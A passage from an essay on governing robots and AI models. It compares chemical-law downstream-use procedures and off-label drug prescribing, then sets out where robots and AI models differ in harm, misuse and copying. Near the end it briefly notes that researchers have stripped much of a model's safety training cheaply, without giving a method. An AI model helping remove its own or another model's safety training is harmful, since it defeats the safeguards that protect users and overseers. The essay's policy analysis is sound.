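2. The supplier assesses the use before the next delivery or within a month of the request, whichever is later. If it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why to the customer and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA).
3. A customer whose use is still not covered normally writes its own safety report and informs ECHA before starting or continuing.

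A customer that uses less than a tonne a year, for example, is exempt but must still control the risk. A customer can also change its working conditions to match the supplier's scenario.

ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts only 1,132 reports from 422 companies and other legal entities between May 2011 and December 2018, about 150 a year for the whole market. The low number could mean that suppliers had covered nearly every use or that many customers never reported theirs. But the count includes 1,076 cases in which the customer had told the supplier about a use and the supplier still had not covered it, so the right to ask for a use to be covered evidently did not guarantee a usable answer.

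Inspectors from 29 countries checked how well companies pass on safety information. In 898 inspections, they found 18% of companies breaking at least one of the rules checked, according to ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* (2018). Companies had systems for passing on the information, but its quality needed to improve significantly. ECHA's *Forum REF-5 Project Report* (2018) cautions that the results may not represent the whole market. In another inspection project, described in Textination's *ECHA*, 18% of the safety data sheets checked lacked a required exposure scenario, though inspectors had also seen compliance improve in recent years.

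A robot maker could copy much of this procedure for business customers. A shop could ask for a new task, and the maker could assess it and unlock it a month later. Someone at home is more likely to ask when the task needs doing immediately, such as partway through cooking a meal. REACH also places downstream-user duties on businesses, not consumers, so it offers no model for getting a householder to write an assessment.

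### How medicine handles an unlisted use

Medicine relies on doctors to judge unlisted uses of a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug for stated conditions after reviewing evidence that it is safe and effective for them. Manufacturers may promote it only for those uses, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others, which is called off-label prescribing.

Off-label prescribing is common. In a 2001 survey described in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*, 21% of US prescriptions for the drugs studied were off-label. Worldwide, 46% of hospitalised children receive off-label prescriptions, according to a 2024 study cited in *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients*. Researchers have often excluded children and pregnant women from trials, so a ban on off-label use would deny them many treatments.

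Many unlisted uses of drugs never get a proper assessment. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* reports that 73% of the off-label prescriptions in a survey lacked scientific evidence. Since 21% of all the prescriptions surveyed were off-label, about 15% of the total were off-label and lacked such evidence. A single doctor may also see too few cases to distinguish a drug's real effect from chance or natural recovery.

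Regulators collect reports of side effects from off-label use. *Off-Label Medication* lists 820 serious events, 130 of them fatal, in the European database between 2001 and 2004. Those figures do not give a rate without the number of patients treated, and a report does not prove that the drug caused the event. Although the system depends on learning from use and has had decades of practice, a review described in *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* found no good evidence to settle whether off-label use causes more adverse reactions in children. Earlier studies had suggested that it might.

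Rules about evidence may reduce poorly supported off-label drug use. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, the share of inpatient off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% in the year after a new law, and the outpatient share fell from 8.3% to 2.5%. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital could explain the drop.

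Chemicals law generally requires a business to assess an unlisted use before going ahead, while medicine lets a trained person, such as a doctor, decide on their own judgement. Either approach can work in a warehouse, because a robot integrator can make the decision a doctor would. A home robot has no equivalent of the doctor, who knows the patient, understands the drug and may be liable for a bad decision. Letting owners try any use they like would allow the same freedom as medicine without the trained and accountable judgement that is its main safeguard.

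### Where robots and AI models differ

The comparison between robots and AI models also has limits. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, warns that many proposed policies do not address what creating powerful AI safely requires.

The example robot can fall on only one or two people at once, and its maker can calculate the energy involved. It can do more damage through what it handles, for instance by setting fire to a building, but only where it is present. A model's output has no comparable physical limit. The damage from a page of attack code depends on who runs it and how many computers have the flaw it exploits. The robot's limits also apply only to one robot at a time. If 10,000 robots install the same faulty update overnight, the harm can spread more like the CrowdStrike failure.

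A model usually causes harm only through other people or systems. A phishing email has to get past a filter and persuade someone to click, and a weapon recipe needs materials and a laboratory. Each step gives somebody other than the model's provider a chance to stop the harm, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor's outside defences make sense. A robot that falls on a toddler harms the child directly, so its maker has to build more of the protection into the machine. AI agents reduce this difference, since an agent that can submit a form or run a program needs no person to carry out the last step.

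Greater skill also affects the risks of accident and misuse differently. A humanoid robot that balances better and recognises more objects should have fewer accidents on the same tasks. A model that gets better at finding software flaws becomes more dangerous in an attacker's hands, although it also becomes more useful to a defender. Testing only the most a robot can do would therefore miss many of its worst hazards, which come from failing at ordinary tasks.

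The comparison between a humanoid robot and an AI model is weakest when it comes to copying. Copying a humanoid means building another 66 kg machine. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit connection can copy in under half an hour. The copy works as well as the original, and the developer can't recall it. Anyone who has it can also change it, and researchers have removed much of a model's safety training for less than 20 cents.

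However, a humanoid's learned controller is itself a model, and people can copy and alter it just as easily. One download may remove a speed limit in that software, but someone has to open the robot to replace a weak motor.
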